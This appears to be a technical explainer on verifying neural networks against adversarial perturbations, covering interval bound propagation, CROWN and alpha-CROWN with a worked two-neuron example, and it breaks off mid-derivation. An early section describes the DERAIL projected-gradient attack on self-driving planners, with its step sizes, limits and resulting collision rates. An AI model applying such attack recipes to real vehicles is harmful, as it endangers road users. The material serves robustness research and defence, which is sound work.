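# Alpha-CROWN and linear bound propagation for certifying self-driving perception against adversarial perturbations

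## What it means to certify a driving network against an attacker

Alpha-CROWN (α-CROWN) is an algorithm for proving statements about neural networks. Given a trained network and a set of possible inputs, it computes a certified bound, which is a number that the network's output cannot pass on any input in that set. It refines CROWN, a 2018 algorithm that bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Both can be used to examine the networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars. Someone who understands such a network can completely change its output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists for a stated image and a stated amount of alteration.

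The camera networks in a car do several jobs. A sign classifier receives an image of a traffic sign and returns a score for each kind of sign it was trained to recognize (43 kinds in the German dataset that most researchers use). The kind with the highest score is its answer. An object detector receives an image of a whole street scene and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence. A steering network receives the view through the windscreen and returns a steering angle. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists published attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, trajectory prediction and laser-scanner perception.

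### One attack in detail

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners, networks that turn camera images directly into the path the car should follow. Each planner has a fixed list of candidate paths (4,096 in GTRS-DP), uses the images to score every candidate, and returns the one with the highest score. No separate geometric check follows, so an attacker only needs to raise the score of one dangerous path above that of the safe one.

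Their attack, DERAIL, does this by changing the pixels of the front camera. Every colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 steps. The attacker uses a copy of the network to compute whether raising or lowering each value pushes the chosen path towards a collision, the road's edge or a sudden stop. The attack moves every value 2 steps in its harmful direction, pulls any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original back to that limit, and repeats this 20 times. The attack, a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), took one to two seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card.

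The table shows the share of driving scenarios that ended in a collision where the car was at fault. The middle column shows results for a rival attack that follows the same rules but tries to disrupt the planner's internal representation of the scene, regardless of where the car ends up.

| Planner | Clean images | Encoder attack | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 1.02% | 38.42% |
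| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 15.98% | 50.65% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 11.19% | 45.04% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 5.66% | 25.82% |

These results come from NAVSIM, a simulation benchmark. The attacker also needs the planner's weights and a way to overwrite the camera feed. These are strong assumptions, which Bouzidi and colleagues make deliberately to represent the strongest case a defender should plan for. The experiment still shows that the planner is vulnerable to changes too small for people to see. In a smaller run on GTRS-Aug, a change of 2 steps per pixel value was enough to produce a collision rate of 30.38%.

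### The question in symbols

To prove anything about such attacks, one first has to say exactly which altered images count. That collection is the perturbation set. The standard choice is the ℓ∞ ball (read "L-infinity ball") of radius ε around an original image x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j }

Each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so DERAIL's limit of 8 steps becomes ε = 8/255. The "ball" is a box, with a separate interval for each pixel value.

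The box is narrow in every dimension, but it has one dimension for each value in the image, and a colour image 30 pixels on a side has 2,700 values. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ permitted images. That number has 1,289 digits, so testing the images one by one is impossible.

Next comes the condition that should hold on all of them. For a classifier this is a matter of margins. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. Suppose a sign classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign the scores 4.0 for "stop", 2.5 for "give way" and 1.0 for "no entry". The margins are 1.5 and 3.0, and the smaller one matters, because "give way" is the answer that would win first. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write this smallest margin as

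h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) )

where f_i(x) is the network's score for class i and y is the correct class. The answer stands as long as h(x) is positive. So the whole problem comes down to one number, the minimum of h over the perturbation set, and to whether that number is greater than zero.

A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, so someone has to choose a tolerance T for how far the angle may move. No algorithm can determine the right tolerance. The margin is T minus the absolute difference between the steering angles on the original and altered images. *UniAda* (2026), a paper on attacking steering networks, describes the usual test similarly, counting an attack as successful when the output moves by more than a preset threshold. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), altering one image shifted the angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. This 2-degree change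 gives a margin of −1 if T is one degree, so the attack succeeds, but a margin of +1 if T is three degrees, so it fails.

Once the margin is defined, the task is the same whatever the network does. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around alpha-CROWN, tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). F can be any margin composed of functions that the software supports.

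### Attacks bound the minimum from above, verifiers from below

Let v* be the true minimum margin over the set. An attack evaluates the margin on particular images in the set. Since v* can't be higher than any of these margins, each one is an upper bound on v*. If an attack finds a margin of zero or less, that image is a counterexample, and the network can't be certified over the set.

A verifier works on the whole set at once and computes a number that v* cannot fall below. If this lower bound is positive, no counterexample exists, and again the matter is closed. Take the stop sign once more. Suppose PGD gets the margin down from 1.5 to 0.4, and a verifier proves that it never drops below −0.2. Then v* lies somewhere between −0.2 and 0.4, and nobody yet knows its sign. The sign may well be positive, with the verifier's estimate merely too pessimistic. A tighter method, one that raises −0.2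 to 0.1, say, would settle the question without any change to the network. That is the gap alpha-CROWN exists to close. (One can tell the same story about the size of the perturbation. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) considers the smallest ε at which an adversarial example appears, and there too attacks supply upper bounds and verifiers lower ones.)

*Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), a lecture by one of CROWN's inventors, describes a network whose accuracy under attack is close to its verified accuracy. The network reads handwritten digits and was trained with verification in mind. At ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, it classified 93.95% of the test images correctly under a PGD attack, and the verifier proved 92.98% safe against every attack within that limit, leaving about one image in a hundred in doubt. At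 ε = 0.4, the figures were 90.53% and 87.94%. Most networks have a far wider gap, and driving networks are larger than digit readers.

A long, unsuccessful attack does not prove that a network is robust, because a different attack may still succeed. In the table above, the encoder attack on DiffusionDrive raised the collision rate only from 0.99% to 1.02%, yet another attack within the same perturbation set causes collisions in more than a third of scenarios. An attack that is generally strong can also fail on a particular network. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Auto-PGD, an automated and generally stronger form of PGD. It did the most damage of the attacks run on openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, where it changed the estimated distance to a car less than 20 metres ahead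 by 34.45 metres on average. Against a stop-sign detector it did almost nothing, leaving the detection score at 95.09%, while random noise lowered the score to 70.49%.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to be robust nearly everywhere but to fail at particular places chosen beforehand. They attacked each network with PGD, using 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a bundle of several strong attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that both attacks missed. On the two networks where they measured the distance, these counterexamples lay within a thousandth of the decision boundary, in regions so thin that a search misses them. The experiment shows that failed attacks, however extensive, do not prove a network is robust. It does not estimate how often ordinary networks hide such flaws, because the inputs were synthetic, with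 at most 75 values each, and the networks were built to deceive.

### Soundness, completeness and the price of an exact answer

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) classifies an algorithm as sound and complete if it computes v* exactly, and as sound but not complete if it computes only a lower bound. Even a program that always answers "don't know" is sound, so the difficulty is in building a verifier that is both sound and useful.

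A query to a verifier therefore has three possible outcomes. Verified means that the software has proved the property, falsified means that it has found a counterexample, and unresolved means that it did neither within the time limit. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) scores tools on these outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earns 10 points for correctly verifying or falsifying a property, gets nothing for an unresolved query, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The large penalty seems about right, since a verifier is useful only if people can trust its answers.

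A verifier can be sound in theory and still give wrong answers because of errors in its code. When Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their networks with planted counterexamples, it reported false properties as verified on two of them. The cause was an unstated assumption about average pooling (a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their mean) in the library that computes its bounds. The developers have since fixed it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN against 3,164 solved queries. That is a good record, but a false "verified" is only detected if somebody can produce a counterexample.

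Exact algorithms are both sound and complete, but people still settle for bounds because of the ReLU, the most common activation function in these networks. It passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each ReLU, a verifier computes pre-activation bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input over all images in the perturbation set. If l is at least zero, the neuron passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is linear on the perturbation set. If every neuron were like this, the whole network would be linear on the set, and v* would be easy to find by setting each pixel value to whichever end of its interval lowers the margin.

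Exact verification is hard because of unstable neurons, those with l below zero and u above it. Each can be on for some permitted images and off for others, so an exact method has to consider both cases. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ linear problems. That is about a million for 20 neurons, and every ten more multiply it by roughly a thousand. A larger ε widens the intervals and makes more neurons unstable. Verifiers can rule out large groups of cases together, so in practice they run much faster than the worst case, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in general. One family of competition problems shows why. It rewrites 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle about whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions, as a question about a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A verifier that was always fast and exact would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most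 computer scientists believe is impossible.

Ladner and colleagues report that verifying a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 neurons each originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. They also describe 60,000 queries, each limited to 1,000 seconds, that α,β-CROWN ran on six image classifiers. It left 2,994 (about 5%) unresolved overall, and 14.33% on one network. The classifiers' training had aimed to make them easy to verify, which training only for accuracy does not do.

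### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one network, one input image and one perturbation set. If the manufacturer retrains the network, or compresses it to fit the car's computer, the result is a different function and the proof no longer applies. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, each with its own perturbation set, and a proof for one frame does not carry over to the next. The traffic-sign problems in VNN-COMP combine three networks, three photographs for each and five values of ε into 45 queries, so a tool that verified them all would cover only nine photographs.

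An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 contains every alteration of the image that changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. It does not contain a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more. It usually does not contain the same sign seen from a slightly different angle either, since moving an edge by one pixel can change the values there by far more than 8 steps. Certifying a network against these changes requires different perturbation sets.

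In the verification literature, "certified" means that a computed bound stayed on the right side of a chosen threshold, as *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) notes. It does not mean that an authority has inspected the system. A certificate covers only a mathematical function and a box of inputs, whereas approval for the road covers the whole vehicle, including its brakes, its other sensors and its behaviour in traffic. According to the same paper, such a proof can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, but cannot replace one.

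## CROWN: bounding a network's output with straight lines

CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin by replacing the unstable ReLUs with straight lines and working backwards from the margin to the pixels. A cruder method, interval bound propagation (IBP), works forwards from the pixels, and its weakness explains most of CROWN's design.

Both methods fit on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, so the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Two hidden neurons feed one output, the margin f:

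z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.4

The true minimum of f is 0.9, so the network's answer is the same for every input in the set. With only two ReLUs, we can check this case by case. Where both neurons are on, f equals 2x₂ + 2.9, which has its minimum of 0.9 at x₂ = −1. Where z₂ is zero or negative, f is at least 1.4. In the remaining case, where z₁ is negative and z₂ is positive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5, so f is again at least 0.9. A good verifier should report this network as robust, but IBP and CROWN both fail to do so.

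### Intervals lose the links between neurons

IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer from the input. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong et al., 2026) gives the rule for a weighted sum. The lower limit of the sum is the bias plus each positive weight times the lower limit of its input and each negative weight times the upper limit of its input. The upper limit of the sum uses the same formula with the input limits swapped. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output limits are the ReLU of its input limits.

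On the small network this takes three lines:

z₁ lies in [−0.5, 3.5] and z₂ in [−2, 2]

ReLU(z₁) lies in [0, 3.5] and ReLU(z₂) in [0, 2]

f is at least 0 − 2 + 1.4 = −0.6

The bound is sound but useless here, because it does not rule out a negative margin. For f to reach −0.6, ReLU(z₁) would have to be 0 while ReLU(z₂) is 2. But z₂ equals 2 only at the input (1, −1), where z₁ is 1.5, so no input produces both values. IBP includes this impossible combination because after the first layer it keeps only a separate range for each neuron, and not how both neurons depend on x₁ and x₂. For example, a neuron minus an exact copy of itself is always 0, but if each copy ranges over [−1, 1], IBP returns [−2, 2].

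In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the intervals grow wider. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, measured the effect on a Transformer that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The attacker may replace one word with a synonym. With ordinary training, the network classified 82.0% of the unaltered test sentences correctly. IBP could verify 0.6% of them against the attacker, while a method based on linear bounds verified 65.0%. But on an LSTM (an older kind of language network) with the same ordinary training, none of the methods they tried, including those based on linear bounds, verified more than 1%.

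IBP does much better on networks trained for it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that with a suitable loss and training schedule, a network adapts until its IBP bound is tight. When Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer this way, IBP verified 76.9% of the sentences, but ordinary accuracy fell by a few points. Such training doesn't help someone who has to check an existing network.

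### Two lines around each ReLU

Only the unstable neurons, those with l below zero and u above it, need an approximation. For each of them the linear relaxation is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every z between l and u

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards at zero, so it stays below this line. The lower line passes through the origin. For positive z it is at or below z because α is at most 1, and for negative z it is at or below zero because α is not negative.

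No other straight line above the ReLU is closer to it over the whole interval, so the upper line is an easy choice. The lower line is harder, because changing α tightens it on one side of zero and loosens it on the other. The gap between the lower line and the ReLU consists of two triangles, one on each side of zero, with a total area of

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2

This area changes linearly with α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They choose the value that gives the smaller area, setting α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise. A neuron that is mostly on therefore gets the line z, and one that is mostly off gets the line 0.

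In the small network, z₁ runs from −0.5 to 3.5. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is 0.125 with α = 1 and 6.125 with α = 0, so CROWN uses the lower line z₁. The upper line is 0.875(z₁ + 0.5). For z₂, which runs from −2 to 2, the upper line is 0.5z₂ + 1. The two choices of lower line give equal areas, in which case the rule gives α = 1.

The lines include values that the ReLU can't produce. At z₁ = −0.5 the lower line has the value −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This error comes from approximating the ReLU with straight lines, and it makes the final bound looser.

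### Substituting backwards from the margin

CROWN starts at the output and writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs, plus a constant. It then replaces each ReLU with whichever of its two lines cannot increase the sum.

The sign of the coefficient decides which line to use. If a ReLU has a positive coefficient, the term gets smaller when the ReLU gets smaller, so CROWN uses the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, the term gets smaller when the ReLU gets larger, so CROWN uses the upper line. (For an upper bound on the margin, the two choices swap.)

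In the small network ReLU(z₁) has coefficient +1 and takes its lower line, z₁. ReLU(z₂) has coefficient −1 and takes its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 1. This gives

f ≥ z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 1.4 = z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.4

Now put in the definitions of z₁ and z₂:

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 1.5) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.9

The right-hand side is linear in the input and never exceeds the margin on the perturbation set. Its coefficients are both positive, so it is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals 1.9 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.1.

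CROWN's bound of −0.1 is much better than IBP's −0.6, but still negative. The gain comes from collecting the terms before minimising. The first neuron contributes +x₁ and the second −0.5x₁, which leaves 0.5x₁. If the two lines were minimised separately, z₁ would contribute −0.5 and −0.5z₂ would contribute −1, for a bound of −1.1. This is worse than IBP's bound because the lines by themselves are looser than intervals here. CROWN does better only because terms cancel when the lines are combined.

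The remaining error comes from the gaps in the lines at (−1, −1), where the linear function is smallest. The real margin there is 1.4, but the lower line for z₁ is 0.5 too low and the upper line for z₂ is 1 too high, so the bound is 1.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.1.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.6 | not certified |
| CROWN | −0.1 | not certified |
| Exact minimum | 0.9 | robust |

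IBP sometimes gives a tighter bound than CROWN. For the upper bound on f, IBP gives 4.9, which is the true maximum, while CROWN with its rule gives 5.15. Both bounds are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the tighter one.

A deeper network only adds repetitions. After the first replacement, the bound is a weighted sum of the pre-activations in the last hidden layer. Each of those is a weighted sum of ReLUs one layer further back. CROWN multiplies the weights out, collects the coefficient of every earlier ReLU, looks at its sign, and picks a line again. With two hidden layers the result is

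f(x) ≥ w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + b

W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and w₃ holds the output weights. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the slopes of the chosen lines, and b collects the biases and the lines' constant terms. The signs in w₃ determine D₂, and the signs in the product w₃D₂W₂ determine D₁, so the computation has to run backwards. In his lecture, Zhang compares this to an ordinary gradient. If the perturbation shrinks to zero, every slope becomes 0 or 1 and the product w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is the gradient of the margin.

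The last step is to minimise a linear function A·x + b over the ℓ∞ ball. Moving pixel value j to the worse end of its interval lowers the function by ε|Aⱼ|, so the minimum is

A·x₀ + b − ε‖A‖₁

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the small network, x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and A = (0.5, 1.5), which gives 1.9 − 2 = −0.1 again.

The output to bound should be the margin itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend subtracting the two classes' output weights first and running the backward pass on the difference. Subtracting an upper bound on the wrong score from a lower bound on the correct one would repeat IBP's mistake at the last step by ignoring that both scores depend on the same pixels. A sign classifier with 43 classes has 42 margins to bound for each image.

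### Pre-activation bounds and the cost of the passes

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must compute those first. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the pixels, so its exact minimum and maximum can be computed in closed form. CROWN bounds each neuron in the second layer by treating it as the output and running a backward pass from it. These bounds determine the second layer's lines, which CROWN then uses to bound the third layer, and so on to the output.

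Errors in l and u affect every later step of the calculation. If a less precise method had given z₂ the range [−3, 3] instead of [−2, 2], its upper line would be 0.5z₂ + 1.5, and CROWN's bound on f would drop from −0.1 to −0.6. The actual limits in the small network are exact, so all of the error comes from the lines. In a deep network, loose lines in one layer widen the limits in the next, which makes that layer's lines looser still.

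Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network of m layers with n neurons each. A backward pass for all n neurons of one layer multiplies n-by-n matrices through the layers before it, and CROWN needs such a pass for every layer. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Most of this work is spent computing the pre-activation bounds. Zhang points out that once those bounds are known, bounding a margin takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

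The obvious way to reduce computation is to find l and u with a faster method. Xu and colleagues describe a hybrid that uses IBP for all the hidden layers and a single backward pass for the output. They recommend it for training, where the software has to compute bounds for every batch of images, although its bounds are looser than full CROWN's.

### Why a better solver would not help

Finding the lowest margin that the lines allow is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proved that CROWN's simple closed-form substitution gives the exact optimum of this program if each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper line, and CROWN and the solver use the same lines throughout. CROWN is also much faster than the solver.

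Therefore, −0.1 is the best bound those particular lines can give for the small network. Proving the network robust requires changing the lines, for instance by optimising their slopes, or splitting the problem into smaller problems.

Larger networks have the same problem. *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example in MathWorks' MATLAB documentation, tests a network that advises a pilot how to turn to avoid another aircraft. With both aircraft's speeds uncertain by 3%, CROWN proves that the advice is always "weak right". At 8% it returns "unproven", because it can't rule out "strong right" or "clear of conflict". The network is still robust at 8%, which can be proved by splitting the range of the other aircraft's speed in two and running CROWN on each half. Splitting one input takes little computation when the network has only five, but an image has thousands, and halving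 the range of a single pixel barely changes the bounds.

### From Fast-Lin to CROWN

CROWN grew out of Fast-Lin, which many of the same people had published half a year earlier in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Fast-Lin already used the sign rule, the layer-by-layer pre-activation bounds and the closed-form minimum. It differs from CROWN in its lower line, which is parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). This keeps the computation simple because the upper and lower bounds on the output share the same coefficients. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same procedure from the dual of the linear program.

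Weng and colleagues measured how large an ε they could certify. Since l and u change with ε, no formula gives the largest value directly. The program tries a value, raises it if the proof succeeds, lowers it if the proof fails, and repeats. They averaged the results over 100 images of handwritten digits, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target. On two toy networks with 20 neurons per layer, the exact verifier Reluplex could find the true smallest ε that changes the answer. With two layers, the true value was 0.078 and Fast-Lin certified 0.031. With three layers, the true value was 0.068 and Fast-Lin certified 0.023. Fast-Lin ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

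Reluplex could not handle the larger networks, which have 1,024 neurons per layer, so the comparison for those networks is with an attack. The table gives average values of ε.

| Layers | Certified by Fast-Lin | Certified by linear programming | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.008 | too slow to run | 0.130 |

As the networks get deeper, the attack needs about the same ε, but the certified value falls to roughly a quarter. On the toy networks, the true value was much closer to the attack's ε than to the certified one. If that holds for the larger networks, most of the growing gap comes from loose bounds rather than real weakness in the deeper networks. The linear-programming column shows that using a solver helps only a little. On the two-layer network, it raised the certified ε by about 10% but took 20.8 seconds per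 image instead of 0.16.

The same paper proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the true smallest perturbation on every network with n neurons, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The proof applies to perturbations measured by the sum of all pixel changes, not to the ℓ∞ ball, but it suggests that fast bounds will always be loose on some networks.

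Zhang and colleagues then let the two lines have different slopes and introduced the smallest-area rule. They tested it against Fast-Lin on the same images and attack targets. For the ℓ∞ ball, the average certified ε on the four-layer digit network rose 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The time per image roughly doubled, to 3.6 seconds on the digit network and 16.7 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, using one processor core. The largest networks in the paper had over 10,000 neurons and took about a minute.

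These were advances in 2018, but the certificates covered only tiny perturbations. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.00169 is less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. On the four-layer digit network, the attack needed an ε thirteen times larger than the one CROWN could certify.

The smallest-area rule is also only a rule of thumb. On the two-neuron network, Fast-Lin's lower line for z₁ is 0.875z₁, and its bound on f is about −0.04, slightly better than CROWN's −0.1. A line can enclose less area and still be looser at the input that determines the bound. Zhang and colleagues showed that their rule gives better bounds on average over 100 images, but not that it does so on every image.

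A group at ETH Zurich independently developed nearly the same method, called DeepPoly. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes it using abstract interpretation, a theory for proving properties of computer programs. DeepPoly stores an interval and two linear constraints for every neuron. Like CROWN, it uses the smallest-area rule to choose a lower slope of 0 or 1 for each ReLU, and it eliminates the hidden layers by back-substitution. MathWorks describes the two algorithms as equivalent, and papers often use the names interchangeably. Singh and colleagues also covered max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image. By splitting the problem into pieces, they gave the first robustness proof for an image under rotation.

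Back-substitution is also the step that takes the most computation in DeepPoly. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, which runs this step on graphics processors and combines it with interval analysis. GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks, but not on those trained against PGD attacks.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The backward pass works for any activation function, as long as two lines enclose the function between l and u. Fast-Lin handled only ReLUs, and much of the CROWN paper is about finding these lines for smooth, S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

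These functions bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the whole interval lies to the right of zero, the straight line between the curve's two end points runs below the curve and serves as the lower line. Any tangent to the curve within the interval runs above it and serves as the upper line. If the whole interval lies to the left of zero, the tangent is the lower line and the line between the end points is the upper line.

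If the interval contains zero, the end-to-end line may cross the curve. CROWN then draws the upper line from the left end of the curve so that it touches the curve to the right of zero. For tanh between −1 and 2, this line starts at (−1, −0.76), has a slope of about 0.82, and touches the curve near 0.46. No formula gives the touching point, so the program finds it by binary search. If the touching point would lie beyond u, the end-to-end line stays above the curve, and CROWN uses that line instead. CROWN draws the lower line the same way, from the right end of the curve to a touching point left of zero.

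On three-layer digit networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ε of 0.026 with ReLUs, 0.021 with sigmoids and 0.012 with tanh. Certification took about 20% longer with sigmoids and tanh than with ReLUs. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, so the results don't show whether tanh makes a network less robust or just harder to bound. Zhang and colleagues also tried enclosing the activation functions with parabolas instead of lines, which worked well on two-layer networks.

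### auto_LiRPA: the same method for any architecture

The networks so far are plain stacks of layers. Networks for camera images usually have branches, skip connections that carry values past several layers, and operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. In the first years after CROWN, researchers worked out the bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues automated this in auto_LiRPA, a software library that accepts a network written in PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning toolkit. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their name for the whole family of methods.)

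The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is one operation. Each type of operation has its own rule for turning a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. The rule for a weighted sum is exact, and the rule for a ReLU uses one of two lines. The library starts at the network's output and applies these rules backwards, much as PyTorch does to compute gradients.

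When a value feeds several later operations, the program must add up the coefficients from all of them before moving on. In the two-neuron network, x₁ receives +1 from z₁ and −0.5 from z₂, and using their sum, 0.5, gave CROWN a better bound than IBP. In a network with skip connections, the program also sums coefficients at hidden nodes, where the sign of the sum determines which line it uses next.

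auto_LiRPA can also work forwards, carrying a linear bound in terms of the input from each node to the next. Every neuron then needs a coefficient for every input value, which for a colour image 30 pixels on a side means 2,700 coefficients per neuron. The backward direction needs only one coefficient per neuron for each margin, so it suits images better.

The program uses the perturbation set only in the last step, when it minimises A·x + b over that set. The method therefore works with any set that makes this minimisation easy, not just the ℓ∞ ball. For the sentences with replaced words, Xu and colleagues replaced the closed-form minimum with a short algorithm that picks the most harmful synonyms, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The bounds are also differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so a program can train the network to make them tighter.

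Training this way used to take a lot of computation, because each image needed a bound on the margin for every wrong class. Xu and colleagues made the training loss the output node, so one backward pass is enough for any number of classes. Training took about three to five times as long as normal training. Without this change, their GPUs ran out of memory on every network they timed on a 200-class dataset.

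They tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same limit that the DERAIL attack on driving planners used. Their best network had a verified error of 66.62%, a record at the time, against 69.56% for the same architecture trained with IBP. The verifier could therefore prove the right answer for only a third of the test images. Even without an attack, the network misclassified 53.71% of the images, far more than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network does.

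## Alpha-CROWN: choosing the lines by optimisation

A verifier needs different lines to improve on CROWN's bound of −0.1 for the two-neuron network. The upper line over each ReLU is already the tightest possible, but the slope α of the lower line can be chosen. Alpha-CROWN adjusts each α by gradient ascent to raise the certified bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a verifier around this idea in *Fast and Complete* and called the method optimised LiRPA. A few months later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the name α-CROWN for the same method in *Beta-CROWN*.

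### Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound

The lower line αz never rises above the ReLU when α is between 0 and 1. Outside this range, the proof is no longer valid. With α = 1.1, the line for z₁ reaches 3.85 at z₁ = 3.5, where the ReLU is 3.5, so a bound built on that line could be false.

Any α within the range gives a valid bound, however it was chosen. The optimiser can therefore stop after any step, and a poorly chosen step size can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The pre-activation bounds l and u in deeper layers are also valid, because they come from backward passes through valid lines.

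Many of the slopes have no effect on a given bound. Wang and colleagues explain that α is free only for an unstable neuron whose coefficient in the backward pass is positive or zero. If the coefficient is negative, CROWN uses the upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

Other activation functions allow similar choices. Le and colleagues extend the method to the PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small learned number instead of setting them to zero. The lower slope can then range from that number to 1. For a sigmoid or tanh, the program can move the point where a tangent touches the curve.

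### The algorithm

Alpha-CROWN looks for the slopes that solve

max over α in [0, 1] of ( min over x in the perturbation set of A(α)·x + b(α) )

where A(α)·x + b(α) is the linear function that CROWN's backward pass produces with those slopes. The inner minimum has the closed form from CROWN, so only the outer maximum needs a search:

1. Compute a first interval for every neuron, for instance with IBP, and give each unstable neuron a starting slope, such as the one CROWN would choose.
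2. Run CROWN's backward pass with the current slopes to get a certified bound.
3. Differentiate that bound with respect to every α.
4. Move every α a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
5. Set any α that has fallen below 0 to 0, and any that has passed 1 to 1. Go back to step 2.

The program stops when the bound is positive, when it no longer improves, or after a fixed number of steps. With zero steps, the method is ordinary CROWN. Step 3 takes no extra mathematics, because PyTorch can automatically differentiate the operations in the backward pass.

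Alpha-CROWN raises the lower bound on the margin by projected gradient ascent on the slopes, clipping them back into their permitted range after each step. The PGD attack also takes projected gradient steps, but it changes pixels to reduce the margin itself.

### Certifying the two-neuron network

In the small network only ReLU(z₁) uses its lower line, so there is one slope to choose. With the same upper line for ReLU(z₂) as before, the backward pass gives

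f ≥ αz₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 1.4 = (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂ + 1.5α + 0.4

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the minimum of the right-hand side is

L(α) = 0.4 + 1.5α − |α − 0.5| − (α + 0.5)

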